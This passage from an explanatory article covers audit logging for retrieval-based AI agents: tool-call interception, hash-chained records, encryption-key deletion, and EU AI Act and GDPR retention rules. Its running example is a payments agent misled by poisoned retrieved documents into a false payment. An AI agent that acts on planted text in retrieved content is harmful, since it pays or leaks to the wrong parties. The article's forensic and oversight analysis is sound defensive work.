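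The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and saves a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These figures include a network round trip, a scan for risks and the policy check, so the hash chain's share of the delay is unknown. It is probably small, since most of Shah and Kathrotia's hash-chained records took only microseconds.

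Aegis saves a tool's full arguments and output. If the payments agent searches through a tool call, the record will contain B, C and A. But simple RAG software often fetches texts before the model runs, without a tool call, so Aegis would have nothing to intercept.

The third tool helps identify which agent wrote each part of a text when the logs are missing. It slightly alters each agent's word choices as the agent writes, in a pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. With four to six agents, the tool attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the correct agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. This evidence could show which agent wrote a false statement, but not which document the agent had retrieved.

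Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out an audit that meets all five conditions on one system. Their results show that keeping signed records while an agent runs is practical, and that recovering the information afterwards is a poor substitute.

### The case for keeping more, and for keeping less

An investigator wants the full text of every retrieval, because nobody knows in advance which text will matter. B looked like an ordinary letter on 12 November, and an investigator with only its hash could not read it or rerun the model with it. Keeping records for a long time matters because a poisoned memory can take effect months after an attacker plants it. Full records can also protect the people whose data leaks. If the agent had shown D to the wrong customer, the company would need the text to tell D's owner what had leaked.

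One reason to keep less is that people rarely use the records. A system that makes a million searches a day collects about 180 million records in six months, and investigators may never open more than a few thousand of them. The rest still contain other people's letters, pay details or medical questions. The log also brings together texts that the permission filters were meant to keep apart, so one stolen password could expose every tenant's data. It can preserve documents after their owners have asked the company to delete them. Saving embeddings instead of text helps little because attackers can often recover short queries from them.

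Retention has a simple effect on the size of a possible theft:

records exposed = records per day × days kept

Cutting retention from 180 days to 30 reduces the number of records from 180 million to 30 million, but an investigator who learns of an attack 45 days after it happens will then find no records from that day.

Both arguments are sound, but they don't apply equally to every field. The strongest privacy objections concern the texts. Identifiers, hashes and versions reveal less, and an investigator can still use them to find the affected runs. A company can therefore delete the texts sooner than the rest of the record, and suspend deletion for any run under investigation. It still has to restrict access to the identifiers, because they can also reveal patterns. The agent's notes should expire before the records they are based on, so that an auditor can trace any note still in use.

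### Reducing the risk without losing the evidence

Access control is the easiest measure. The company can give investigators access to specific runs instead of the whole log, require a second person's approval, and record every time someone reads an entry. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes guidance on the EU's AI Act, advises companies to define who may see logs and under what conditions. Access controls limit misuse by staff, but they don't reduce the amount of data available to an attacker who gets past them.

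Redaction removes sensitive details before the harness saves a record. In the payments case, the account numbers are sensitive, but they are also the evidence. If the software replaces every one with "[account]", nobody can tell account B from account A.

A keyed hash is a better replacement. It computes a code from the text and a secret key. The same account number always gives the same code, so an investigator can match codes without seeing the number. An ordinary hash would not protect an eight-digit account number, because a computer can try all 100 million possibilities in under a minute. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in their audit records. But anyone who reruns the model needs the original text, because the model may respond differently to a code.

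The company can keep the originals in a separate text store and put only their hashes in the chained records, so that it can delete a text without changing the chain. Shah and Kathrotia recommend access controls or encryption for such a store. For short or predictable texts, the hash should again include a secret or random value, which the company deletes along with the text. Otherwise, someone could use the remaining hash to confirm a guess about the text.

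Some companies may prefer to keep the texts inside the chained records, where nobody can remove them without breaking the chain. They can instead make a text unreadable by deleting its encryption key:

1. The harness creates a random key for the text and encrypts the text with it.
2. It puts the encrypted text in the record and calculates the record's hash as usual.
3. It stores the key somewhere else.
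4. When the text has to go, the company destroys every copy of the key.

Deleting the key leaves the encrypted bytes unchanged, so the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can read the text. Storing a 32-byte key for each search takes only 32 MB a day for a million daily searches.

The company has to decide how much each key covers. With one key per day, deleting a single customer's data would destroy the evidence from every other search that day. With one key per text, the company can be more selective, but deleting one person's data from a letter that names three people would still make the whole letter unreadable. Deleting the key also does not remove copies of the text in backups, exported files or an investigator's notes.

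Key deletion also gives a dishonest employee a new way to destroy evidence. The employee could delete the keys for B and C, and the chain would still be valid. The log should therefore contain a chained record of every key deletion, including who was responsible and why, and the system should block the deletion of keys for runs under investigation.

Nian and colleagues mention selective recording, redaction and cryptographic methods as possible ways to reconcile audits with privacy, but they don't establish which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

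### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on logs, which apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems in certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. An agent that screens CVs would probably be high-risk. The payments company may have no duties under these articles, because an agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk.

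| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None |
| 19 | Providers, who develop the system or have it developed and supply it under their own name | Keep the automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system under their own authority | Keep the automatic logs under their control | Six months |

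The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

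Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Both allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation those rules require.

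None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and set 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

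Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission may limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to some Annex I products where other EU product law gives equivalent protection.

### What data protection law requires

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to retrieval records that contain personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. A self-employed supplier's account number is personal data, though a large company's usually isn't. The fact that accounts clerk 218 ran the search is also personal data, and it remains readable even if the company deletes the encryption key for B.

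Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Under Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires. The main exceptions are for archives, research and statistics. The Carter Center reproduces both provisions in its library of legal texts.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the data are no longer necessary. Fieldfisher's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* gives the UK version of this rule. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a company must also set a retention period, or criteria for one, and erase data without waiting for a request.

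The right to erasure has exceptions that matter to investigators. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. After the false payment, the company could probably use the legal claims exception to keep B, C and the records of the run. Keeping every text from every search in case of a future claim would be harder to justify.

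The AI Act's amended Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific provisions on bias testing and on regulators' test programmes. Once the logging duties apply, a provider or deployer can point to a legal obligation to keep the required logs for six months. That argument is much weaker for texts the Act doesn't require them to keep.

### Whether the law requires retrieved texts

None of these provisions expressly requires a company to log the texts an AI system retrieves. Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act refer to events and logs without mentioning document searches, and the GDPR rules limit what a company keeps. Even for biometric systems, Article 12 requires the logs to cover the database and the matching input, but not the full contents of the records the search returned. The three AI Act articles don't require hash chains or signatures either.

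Still, a high-risk RAG system arguably must record some details of its retrievals. One of the purposes in Article 12 is identifying risks, and a retrieval seems relevant to that if a poisoned CV could make a recruitment agent recommend the wrong person. The Commission has to issue guidelines on the article and could settle the question there. The appliedAI Institute already recommends recording input and output data, which for a RAG model would include the retrieved texts, but its guidance isn't law.

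The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, order operators it supervises to keep all data it considers necessary to assess compliance. Most of these operators supply both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or run a very large online platform. Such an order could cover retrieved texts, but only those the company still has.

Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it doesn't give the deployer a right to the provider's records when the provider runs the search, as with Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company that expects to investigate what its agents retrieved therefore needs a contract that specifies which texts the provider will save, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over.
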